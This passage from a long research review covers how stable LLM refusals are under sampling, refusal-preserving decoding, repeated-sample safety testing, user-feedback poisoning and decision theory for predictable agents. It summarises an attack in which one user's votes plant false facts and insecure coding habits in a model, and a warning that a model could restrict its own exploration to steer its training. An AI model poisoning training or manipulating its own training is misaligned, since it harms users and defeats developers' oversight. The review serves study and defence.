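| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but did not make them comply more often. The models complied fully least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0 per cent of answers. Larsen suspects that some of the answers at that temperature were too incoherent to comply with any request.

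Many of the changes were also smaller than a switch from refusal to full compliance. The average share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9 per cent to 11.4 per cent if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8 per cent if it counts as compliance. Much of the inconsistency came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. By Larsen's measure, 89 per cent of these requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

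The labels sometimes changed even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the chosen word when two are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical answers to 73 per cent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 per cent. The judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times.

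Earlier work by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that random sampling had little effect on how often models fulfil unsafe requests. Their benchmark, *SORRY-Bench*, contains 440 such requests on 44 topics. They ran it three times on 26 open models at temperature 0.7, and each model's overall score barely changed. They then repeated the test on six models at temperature 0. Four fulfilled slightly more requests and two slightly fewer, with changes between −3 and +5 percentage points. They say they lacked the resources to test a wider range of temperatures.

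Xie and colleagues compared a model's total score from one run to the next, while Larsen checked whether the answer to each request stayed the same. Suppose the result for each of 88 requests out of 440 is as random as a coin toss. About 44 requests would get a different result between two runs. But most of these changes would cancel out, and the total in each run would typically be within about five requests, or one percentage point, of its average.

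Larsen's larger number of answers also makes a change more likely to show up. If a model gives an unusual answer to a request 5 per cent of the time, the probability of seeing the inconsistency is about 14 per cent with three answers and 64 per cent with 20. The choice of models, judges and labels may explain some of the remaining difference. The results are compatible because a model's average refusal rate can be stable even when its answers to many individual requests are not.

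### Keeping refusals stable

Writers and researchers sometimes want a high temperature because it makes a model's answers more varied. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) proposes a rule that allows this without weakening refusals. The software starts generating the model's greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the answer keeps matching, the software completes it and sends it to the user. As soon as it stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature.

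The check can be short because refusals are so similar. With greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark began with the same four words. If a request passes the check, the model samples its response with exactly the same probabilities as it would without the rule.

Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. About half of the prompts called for a refusal. They used ten seeds at each of three temperatures, all at least as high as the highest in Larsen's study. The results below are for the highest of the three.

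| | Ordinary sampling | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals that remained refusals in a sampled answer, on average | 91.9% | 98.3% |
| Greedily refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, by model | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

If every refusal had the same 8.1 per cent chance of failing under ordinary sampling, about 57 per cent would fail at least once in ten samples. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Part of the difference is because incoherent answers count as failures only in the first row.

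For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the rule increased the typical response time by 2 to 4 per cent. Writing a full greedy answer first would nearly double the response time. A variant that also reads the model's internal activity added at most 0.5 per cent.

The rule preserves only the refusals that a model already makes at temperature 0, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It does nothing about harmful requests that the model answers at that setting. The rule identifies a refusal by its opening, and it missed about 20 per cent of Qwen 2.5's refusals, although the sampled answers to most of those prompts were refusals anyway.

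### Consequences for safety testing

A safety test should estimate how often a model fails on each request. A model that fails on a request half the time still passes three tries in a row one time in eight. The test report should state the number of answers per request, the temperature and the judge, because each can change the result.

The number of answers needed per request depends on what the tester wants to know. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label of a single answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of requests, and that using ten answers raised this to 97.8 per cent. At temperature 0, one answer matched the most common of the five results for 98.7 per cent of requests. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test combines several temperatures.

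These sample sizes are enough to find a model's usual response, but not a rare failure. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, its most common label is still refusal. A tester needs hundreds of answers to find failures with a probability of 1 in 100, and a developer who cares about serious harm needs this larger test.

Testing only at temperature 0 is also misleading if users receive answers at another setting. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), every model scored well when tested with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. Because such a small test can hide failures, the researchers then retested the same models with more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports harmful answers at every temperature it covers, so a low temperature doesn't guarantee safety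 either.

Few developers have the resources to sample thousands of answers to every prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses how to divide a limited number of samples among prompts. The tester first collects a few answers to each prompt, then uses the remaining samples on the prompts that have not failed yet but seem most likely to. A large test also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a person should read the answers the judge flags.

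### Ratings decide what the model learns

A language model explores during training by sampling answers. As in a bandit problem, the developer receives ratings only for the answers the model produced, and those ratings determine which answers are reinforced. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model might restrict its own exploration during training and so influence what it learns.

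Some ratings come from paid annotators and others from ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal, and the updated model flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the votes as one of several changes that each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that users' votes can affect a model that millions of people use.

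A user who votes dishonestly poisons the model's rewards at their source, whereas attackers on bandit algorithms usually alter rewards on the way to the learner. Developers had several reasons to think dishonest voting was a small risk. Other users' votes should outweigh those of one person. Earlier research suggested that training on ratings mostly changes a model's style and leaves its factual knowledge alone. And users can only vote on the model's answers, not write the answers that go into the training data.

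### What one user's votes changed

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one user can change what a model tells everyone else. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, like any other user, but cannot see or edit the training data.

They used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO). For each rated answer, KTO calculates a loss, which training tries to reduce:

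loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. z measures how far the new model has moved from the original overall, β sets how strongly the votes count, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If an answer becomes twice as likely, r rises from 0 to 0.69, which lowers the loss if the answer got a thumbs-up and raises it if it got a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes answers that get a thumbs-up more likely, whether or not the votes were honest.

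The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones and tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, treat false financial news as true, and routinely write code that skips a standard security check. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the normal one.

| Change | Attacker's ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without the attack | After the attack |
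|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The news results are averages over four false headlines, with 60 training runs for each headline at each setting. Five times as many ordinary ratings weakened the attack but did not stop it. The changes also appeared when the model answered questions without the attacker's prompts, so they could affect other users.

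For comparison, an attacker who could write directly into the training data raised the figure for invented animals to 97 per cent. Being limited to votes therefore weakened the attack, but it was still quite harmful.

The attacks barely affected the model's score on a general knowledge test, which stayed at about 60 per cent. A developer who checked only such scores after an update would not notice anything wrong.

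### Limits of the result and possible defences

The attacker supplied a much larger share of the ratings than one person could on a large public service. The share was 10 per cent for the invented animal, 9 to 33 per cent in the news results above, and 40 per cent for the insecure code. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings are enough to change the model's code, but 40 per cent of 5,000 ratings is 2,000. One person might manage 2,000 ratings, but they would be a tiny fraction of the feedback on a service with millions of users.

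The ordinary ratings came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, so the researchers expected them to have little effect on the model. New ratings from honest users who asked about the same subjects might counteract the attack better.

The effect on facts was weak when the model wrote open-ended answers, and choosing a false statement in a multiple-choice question is a smaller change than stating it unprompted. The main experiments also used only one small model, two invented animals, four headlines and one security flaw. Hilel and colleagues note that commercial providers may already filter feedback in ways that would stop the attack. The study shows that votes alone can change more than a model's style, but it doesn't establish how easily one person could change a commercial model.

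Hilel and colleagues discuss defences only in general terms. They advise developers not to train on unfiltered user feedback, and told major providers about the weakness. A developer could also limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data, although an attacker with many fake accounts could get around the limit.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes changing the training method. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer is better. The robust versions are designed to tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, much as robust bandit algorithms tolerate a limited amount of corruption. Earlier defences for stored preference data dealt mainly with random errors. The paper also cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need many of them to mislead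 the model. However, Hilel and colleagues' attacker also chooses the prompts, and so has more freedom than one who only reverses labels on existing data.

Group relative policy optimisation trains a model without votes. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them by fixed rules, and training reinforces those that did better than the rest of the group. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that false preference labels can't enter this process, because it uses no outside labels. The method works for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not for judging whether a reply is tactful. The protection also depends on the developer controlling the computers that generate the answers. The paper cites an attack on a decentralised version, in which untrusted participants supplied the answers.

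## Opponents who predict the agent's choice

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a penny if the sides match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows this can always show heads and gain an average of 20 pennies in 100 rounds. An opponent who can predict every move gains all 100. But a player who picks a side by a fair coin toss that nobody can predict breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

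Most people are predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that predicts people's moves in that game and had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it had lost in about 2.2 million rounds. A computer agent can toss a simulated coin, but an opponent that knows the generator and its seed can predict the result. An opponent that can't predict the result may still predict that the agent will toss a coin, and punish it for doing so.

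### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have studied predictable agents since 1969 through Newcomb's problem. You may take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a very accurate predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because it judges an act by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since it judges an act by what it indicates and that choice is strong evidence that the box contains the million.

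Against an opponent who predicts their choices, people who follow causal decision theory usually leave with less money than people who don't. Defenders of the theory reply that the predictor gave those people a worse choice. In these cases, the theory's followers never leave with less than they brought. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist pays and loses money, even though they could have walked away for free.

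### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

1. The seller expected the buyer to take at most one box, so at least one box contains $3.

2. The buyer's probabilities that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

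3. Buying a box can't change yesterday's prediction, so causal decision theory values each box by the probability the buyer gave it before taking his own choice into account. At least one box is then worth ½ × $3, or $1.50.

4. That box costs $1, so buying it promises a gain of at least $0.50. Buying nothing gains nothing, so the buyer buys.

5. The seller is right three times in four, so the box he picks contains money with probability 0.25. It is worth $0.75, and he loses $0.25 on average.

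Once the buyer has paid, he will agree with the last step because he knows which box he chose. Evidential decision theory takes this into account beforehand and recommends buying nothing.

The seller's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys is worth about $0.95 on average.

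Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing, but on Monday he can't commit to refusing on Tuesday.

### Can the buyer escape by tossing a coin?

If the buyer chooses a box by flipping a fair coin that the seller can't predict, the chosen box is full at least half the time. The buyer then pays $1 for a box worth at least $1.50 on average, so the seller loses money on average.

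Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the buyer may not have such a coin. If he is a deterministic program and the seller has his source code, she can run it to see what he will do. Causal decision theory also gives the buyer no positive reason to toss a coin, because it values a toss between two boxes at the average of the two, which is never more than the value of the better one. A buyer who thinks the boxes equally good could just as well take the one that comes first alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

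The seller can also penalise randomising. She may not know how a coin toss will land, but she may well foresee that the buyer will use one, and she can then leave both boxes empty. This penalty alone does not restore her profit, because a buyer who suspects that she expects him to toss a coin will think both boxes are probably empty. Under causal decision theory, he should then keep his dollar.

The scheme works again if the seller watches for a coin toss and empties the boxes after seeing one. Tossing the coin then causes the loss, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory won't toss it. The buyer instead buys a box without tossing, as in the original offer.

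Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that a seller who can only predict the toss could put more money in the boxes, to make up for the buyer's suspicion that they are empty. The seller must then predict much more accurately. If the buyer is 90 per cent sure that both boxes are empty, he may give each box only a 5 per cent chance of being full, so a full box has to contain more than $20. The seller then profits only if the box the buyer chooses is full less than 5 per cent of the time.

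### How causal decision theorists respond

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory but doesn't find buying a box appealing. Schwarz (2021), in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects step 3 because it uses the buyer's beliefs from before he deliberated. A rational choice should still look best at the moment of choosing. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he should become more confident that the seller foresaw this and left it empty, so box 2 looks better. If he leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full. No option is stable, so Schwarz recommends staying undecided and letting chance determine the choice. If the seller can't foresee the result, the buyer profits on average and does better than someone who follows evidential decision theory.

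Like the coin, this reply depends on unpredictability. If the seller can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, neither choosing nor remaining undecided is stable. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz is unsure what to conclude about such cases, and considers several verdicts, including that every option is irrational and that rationality gives no guidance. Schwarz also calls the theory that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack a "strawman". In the comments, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow partly disagrees, pointing out that some philosophers do defend a version without the stability requirement.

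Another response is to make the buyer risk-averse. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) applies this to a similar problem with a safe option. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, the other holds the full $100. If the predictor expected you to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The boxes are worth $50 on average, so an agent following ordinary causal decision theory never takes the envelope. Solomon's risk-averse version gives less weight to good outcomes that are uncertain, for example by squaring their probabilities. With a 50 per cent chance that the predictor expected the envelope and 25 per cent for each box, each box is then worth $31.25, so the agent takes the envelope.

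The same rule would help only in part in the Adversarial Offer, which Solomon does not discuss. The rule values a 50 per cent chance of $3 at ¼ × $3, or $0.75, so a buyer who thinks each box is as likely to be full as empty would not pay $1 for one. But a buyer who expects to decline should be 75 per cent sure that both boxes are full. Even if the seller wrongly expected him to buy one box, the other is full, so the buyer should be about 88 per cent sure of each. The rule then values a box at about $2.30, so he would want to buy one.

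Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more cautious rule. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each purchase by the set under which it does worst. Under this rule he buys nothing, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### An agent that does not know it is predictable

One might expect a real agent to learn from its losses. Suppose it plays a repeated game against an accurate predictor. In each round, the agent can say 0, say 1 or leave. If its answer matches the prediction, it loses 1 point and plays again. If the answer differs, it wins 3 points and the game ends.

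The agent picks its answers with a simulated coin and wrongly believes that nobody can predict it, so it expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 point from each round. The predictor knows the seed, so the agent loses every time. If the agent's model of the world doesn't include the possibility of a predictor that can foresee its coin, it has to attribute each loss to bad luck, and after a thousand losses it still expects to gain a point from the next round.

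An agent that follows causal decision theory can make the same mistake without a coin. Whatever it believes about the prediction, it gives at least one of the two answers at least a 50 per cent chance of differing from the prediction. If it treats the prediction as unrelated to its own choice, it always expects to gain at least 1 point by choosing that answer.

To recover, the agent needs a better model of itself that allows its choices and the predictions to be linked. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that the predictor is always right, and otherwise assumes a 50 per cent chance of winning each round. Each loss doubles the odds that the predictor is always right, from 1:99 at the start to 128:99 after seven losses. Another round then has a negative expected value, so the agent leaves, having lost 7 points. If the starting probability were zero, the agent would keep playing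 however many rounds it lost.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when learning agents face such opponents. In its model, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. For example, drivers who know that a self-driving car is always careful may cut in front of it more often. The agents are value-based, meaning they estimate the reward of each action and favour the action with the highest estimate.

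The central concept is ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given how the environment responds to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, assuming that its random exploration fades away and that its estimates become accurate once its policy has settled. If another action were better, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would switch.

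A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes only the opaque box. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is therefore better at every p, and the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. But a policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box and earns 10. A learner that keeps testing both actions can't settle on always taking one box.

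A learner that stops testing its other actions can settle on taking one box. It then needs accurate estimates only for the actions it still takes, and Bell and colleagues prove only that those actions must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, including one that always takes one box. Too little exploration could therefore leave the agent with the best policy, or just as easily with a bad one.

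In games like matching pennies, ratifiability protects the agent against an opponent who knows its policy. Bell and colleagues give the example of a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and who dies if Death has gone to the same city. Death knows the man's policy but not the result of the coin flip he uses to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy.

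Some learners still can't choose evenly between the two cities, because epsilon-greedy selection always has a favourite. Death usually goes to the favourite, which makes the other city look better, so the learner keeps switching favourites. Spending half its days in each city would not save it, because Death responds to its current policy. If the learner and Death each independently pick the favourite 95 per cent of the time, the learner survives only 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin.

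A learner that chooses by temperature can mix its actions evenly. In a version of the story where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, such learners reliably found that policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among them, and any learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that in this problem a learner whose temperature falls towards zero almost surely never settles on a policy.

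Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors when the agent earns 1 point for a win and loses 10 for a defeat, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. In five runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching their favourite action, and stayed with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that even the frequency with which these learners take each action never converges.

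They mention that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the reward of whole policies instead of single actions. They do not test this, and how practical it would be is an open question.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment because it is too complicated.

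An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It values each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst, and picks the policy with the best worst case, much like the cautious buyer who keeps his dollar. In symbols, the value of a policy is

the minimum, over all hypotheses, of λ × (expected reward) + b.

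Here λ is the weight of the hypothesis, and the offset b records the value of possibilities that observations have since ruled out. The offset is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, so that they don't conflict the way the buyer's choices on Monday and Tuesday do.

Aryal and colleagues first confirmed that the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when every hypothesis has a probability. They then tested it on two arms whose chances of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always picked arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2, but with some other priors it would pick arm 1 and might average only 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to arm 1, even if that arm keeps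 doing better, because an opponent could be using those rewards as bait.

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contained $10 or nothing and the transparent box contained $1. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent made the better choice at every level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test does not show that such an agent could discover that it is predictable.

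The last test did involve learning. One arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points (about 1 per cent, judging by the published regrets). The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and some of their probabilities were badly wrong. The table leaves out a second type of Bayesian agent, which used Thompson sampling and had similar results.

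| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but only as well as the one with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution about the trap led it to pick the worse arm almost every time. Each such pick added 0.4 to its regret, so its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to about 99 picks.

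Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with few hypotheses in which the state doesn't change, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

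## Environments that respond to exploration itself

An agent's experiments can mislead it if the environment responds differently to them than to deliberate choices. Researchers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, have studied this problem for agents that reason about their own programs. Most of their results are in online posts, some of which only sketch the proofs.

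### The $5 and $10 problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It wrongly believes that it will get nothing if it tries to take the $10, so it takes the $5. Like the agent with the dogmatic prior, it can correctly predict the result of taking the $5 every time and never discover that it is wrong about the $10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how this can happen to an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor. Logical inductors estimate the probability of statements that reasoning alone could settle, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. An agent that knows its own code is uncertain about its own choice in the same way, because the choice is the output of a program it has not finished running. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action avoid the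 issue by treating the agent as separate from its environment.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as a price in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Simple programs called traders buy and sell the shares. Prices must be set so that no efficient trading strategy can earn unlimited profits with limited risk. As a result, the method learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent long before it can calculate the digit. The method is too inefficient for practical use, and it does not itself make decisions.

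Garrabrant's agent uses a market to estimate the value of taking $5 and the value of taking $10, then picks the option with the higher estimate. The estimates come from conditional bets. If the agent takes the $5, the market cancels every bet on the value of taking the $10 and refunds the stakes. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and uses it to keep the estimate for the $5 correct and the estimate for the $10 at zero. The agent then takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the $5 are accurate and its bets on the $10 are refunded, so it can do the same in the next round.

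A researcher who writes as Diffractor objects to this argument in the 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge*. Once the market has a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, other traders can bet on it without risk and in huge amounts, which overwhelms the rich trader. Diffractor still suspects that an agent can settle on the $5 in another way. Readers of Garrabrant's post also noted that an agent that can prove what each note is worth does not need to explore. The harder cases are those where it can't prove this and has to generalise from experience.

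Rare exploration solves the $5 and $10 problem. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes any action whose market probability is below ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent takes the $10 whenever the market probability that it will take the $5 is above 99 per cent. The market then settles the bets on the $10, and a trader who bet that it was worthless loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $5 in at most a fraction ε of rounds.

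Garrabrant warns that random experiments could be disastrous, but considers it a more serious problem that the same action may have different results depending on why the agent takes it.

### What an unexpected action reveals

Suppose the agent's payoff is the amount it takes plus a bonus of 100 × p, where p is the probability the market assigned to the agent taking the $5.

| Probability p | Payoff for taking $5 | Payoff for taking $10 |
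|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that always takes the $5 earns 105. If it takes the $10 as a rare experiment that the market did not expect, it earns 110. It concludes that the $10 is better and takes it more often, so p falls, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up earning 10. An experiment with the $5 then earns only 5, so the agent has no reason to switch back. If it experiments in 1 per cent of rounds, it averages about 104 while it favours the $5 and about 11 once it favours the $10.

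The agent correctly measured what each action earns when nobody expects it, but it needed to measure what each action earns when taken habitually. Policy regret measures this difference, and Bell and colleagues found a similar result for reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem.

If the predictor could foresee the agent's experiments, the agent would learn the opposite, to take the $5. It would earn 10 when it tried the $10, because the predictor would expect that choice, and 105 when it took the $5. (Garrabrant's text has the agent settle on the $10 in this case, which appears to be a slip.) The agent suffers in the original problem because the predictor can't foresee its experiments, whereas in most of the attacks on random numbers an agent suffers because someone can.

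Exploration can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. An exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar ability who tries to copy it. Both cooperate at first, but the agent sometimes defects at random and earns 5 because the opponent doesn't expect it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting and earning 1.

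### Letting others predict the experiments

*Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) considers choosing the experimental rounds by a simple rule that others can predict. The agent would then learn what happens when it takes an action reliably. Demski names two problems with this idea.

- The agent can foresee the experiments too. In all other rounds it knows that it will take the $5, so the market cancels the bets on the $10. A trader can then be accurate about the $10 in experimental rounds and wrong about it in the rest without losing money.

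- In a game, other players can exploit a predictable action. An agent that announces its cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma invites the other player to defect, so it learns that cooperation does not pay.

Demski suggests dealing with exploitation by exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. If it expects the other player to cooperate 60 per cent of the time, it might cooperate 61 per cent. With the payoffs above, an opponent who always cooperates with NicerBot earns 3 per round, and one who always defects earns only a little more than 1. Two NicerBots push each other's cooperation up towards 100 per cent. An agent can learn that this policy works well if it sometimes tries the policy and lets the other player see that it is doing so.

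Opponents that use ordinary random exploration would still defect against NicerBot, presumably because their own surprise defections seem to increase their reward. A shrewd opponent might also refuse to cooperate until the agent tried an even more generous policy.

Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy at an early stage of its reasoning, so that it can't foresee its own experiments. The early stage can't predict which policy it will try, but other parties who reason for longer can. The agent then continues reasoning and uses its later beliefs to carry out the policy. In the example with the bonus, before setting p, the market would see whether the agent had chosen "take the $5" or "take the $10". The agent would find that the first policy earns 105 and the second earns 10.

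Choosing a policy early also helps when the agent knows something that the predictor does not. In Garrabrant's other example, a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the agent can work it out. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to $100 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that decides after working out the bit always takes the $10, because it is worth $5 more in either case, and earns $10. An agent that chose its policy beforehand could plan to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. It would then earn $5 or $110, an average of $57.50.

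Later in 2017, Demski developed the two-stage method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It solves the $5 and $10 problem and several problems with predictors if the early stage comes at the right time. The agent's beliefs are still unreliable if it chooses too early, but waiting too long lets it learn things that distort the choice. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to choose.

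### A troll that punishes experiments

The two-stage method does not solve Troll Bridge, a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Demski (2019) explained in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll or wade through a stream. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which includes random exploration. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading is worth 0. In the repeated version, the agent faces the same choice every day.

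If an ordinary epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 starts out expecting the bridge to be slightly worse than the stream, it takes the stream whenever it isn't exploring. It crosses the bridge only when a random pick tells it to, which happens on about 50 of the first 1,000 days. The troll blows up the bridge each time, so the learner records −10 for every crossing and never crosses by choice. It loses about 500 points over those days, but would earn about 8,500 if it crossed whenever it wasn't exploring.

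The learner's records contain no deliberate crossings, but they are correct, as are those of the shop whose rival matches every test of a lower price. Someone who knew the seed of a real epsilon-greedy learner could, like the troll, punish only its random picks. If the troll could not tell random crossings from deliberate ones, it would have to punish all crossings or none.

A learner that initially expects the bridge to be better than the stream crosses by choice, earns 10 and usually keeps crossing. But there is about a 1 in 19 chance that its first crossing is a random pick. If it judges the bridge by its average result so far, that average is then −10, and it never crosses by choice.

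Demski does not fault the ordinary learner's reasoning, since it stops doing something that has hurt it every time and could have crossed with a better starting belief. A stricter troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. No learner could then succeed, because building that record requires a safe crossing. Demski considers this an unfair problem rather than evidence of a fault in the learner.

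### An agent that proves it should not cross

Agents that reason about their own code can fail at Troll Bridge whatever their initial beliefs. The argument depends on Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can describe programs and proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The theorem states that if such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. So the system can't establish that provability implies truth for any statement it can't prove.

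Agents that choose by looking for proofs have their own version of the $5 and $10 problem. If an agent could prove that it will not take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. It would then reject the $10, which would make the original proof correct. Löb's theorem shows that such spurious proofs can arise. The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action it has proved it won't take. A consistent agent that follows this rule can never prove in advance that it will avoid an action.

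Demski regards random exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule. The rule stops an agent from ruling out an action by logic, and exploration gives it data on every action. The agent in the proof uses both:

- On a small share of days it explores, and tosses a coin to decide whether to cross.

- On other days, if it gives one of the actions a probability of zero, it takes that action.

- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

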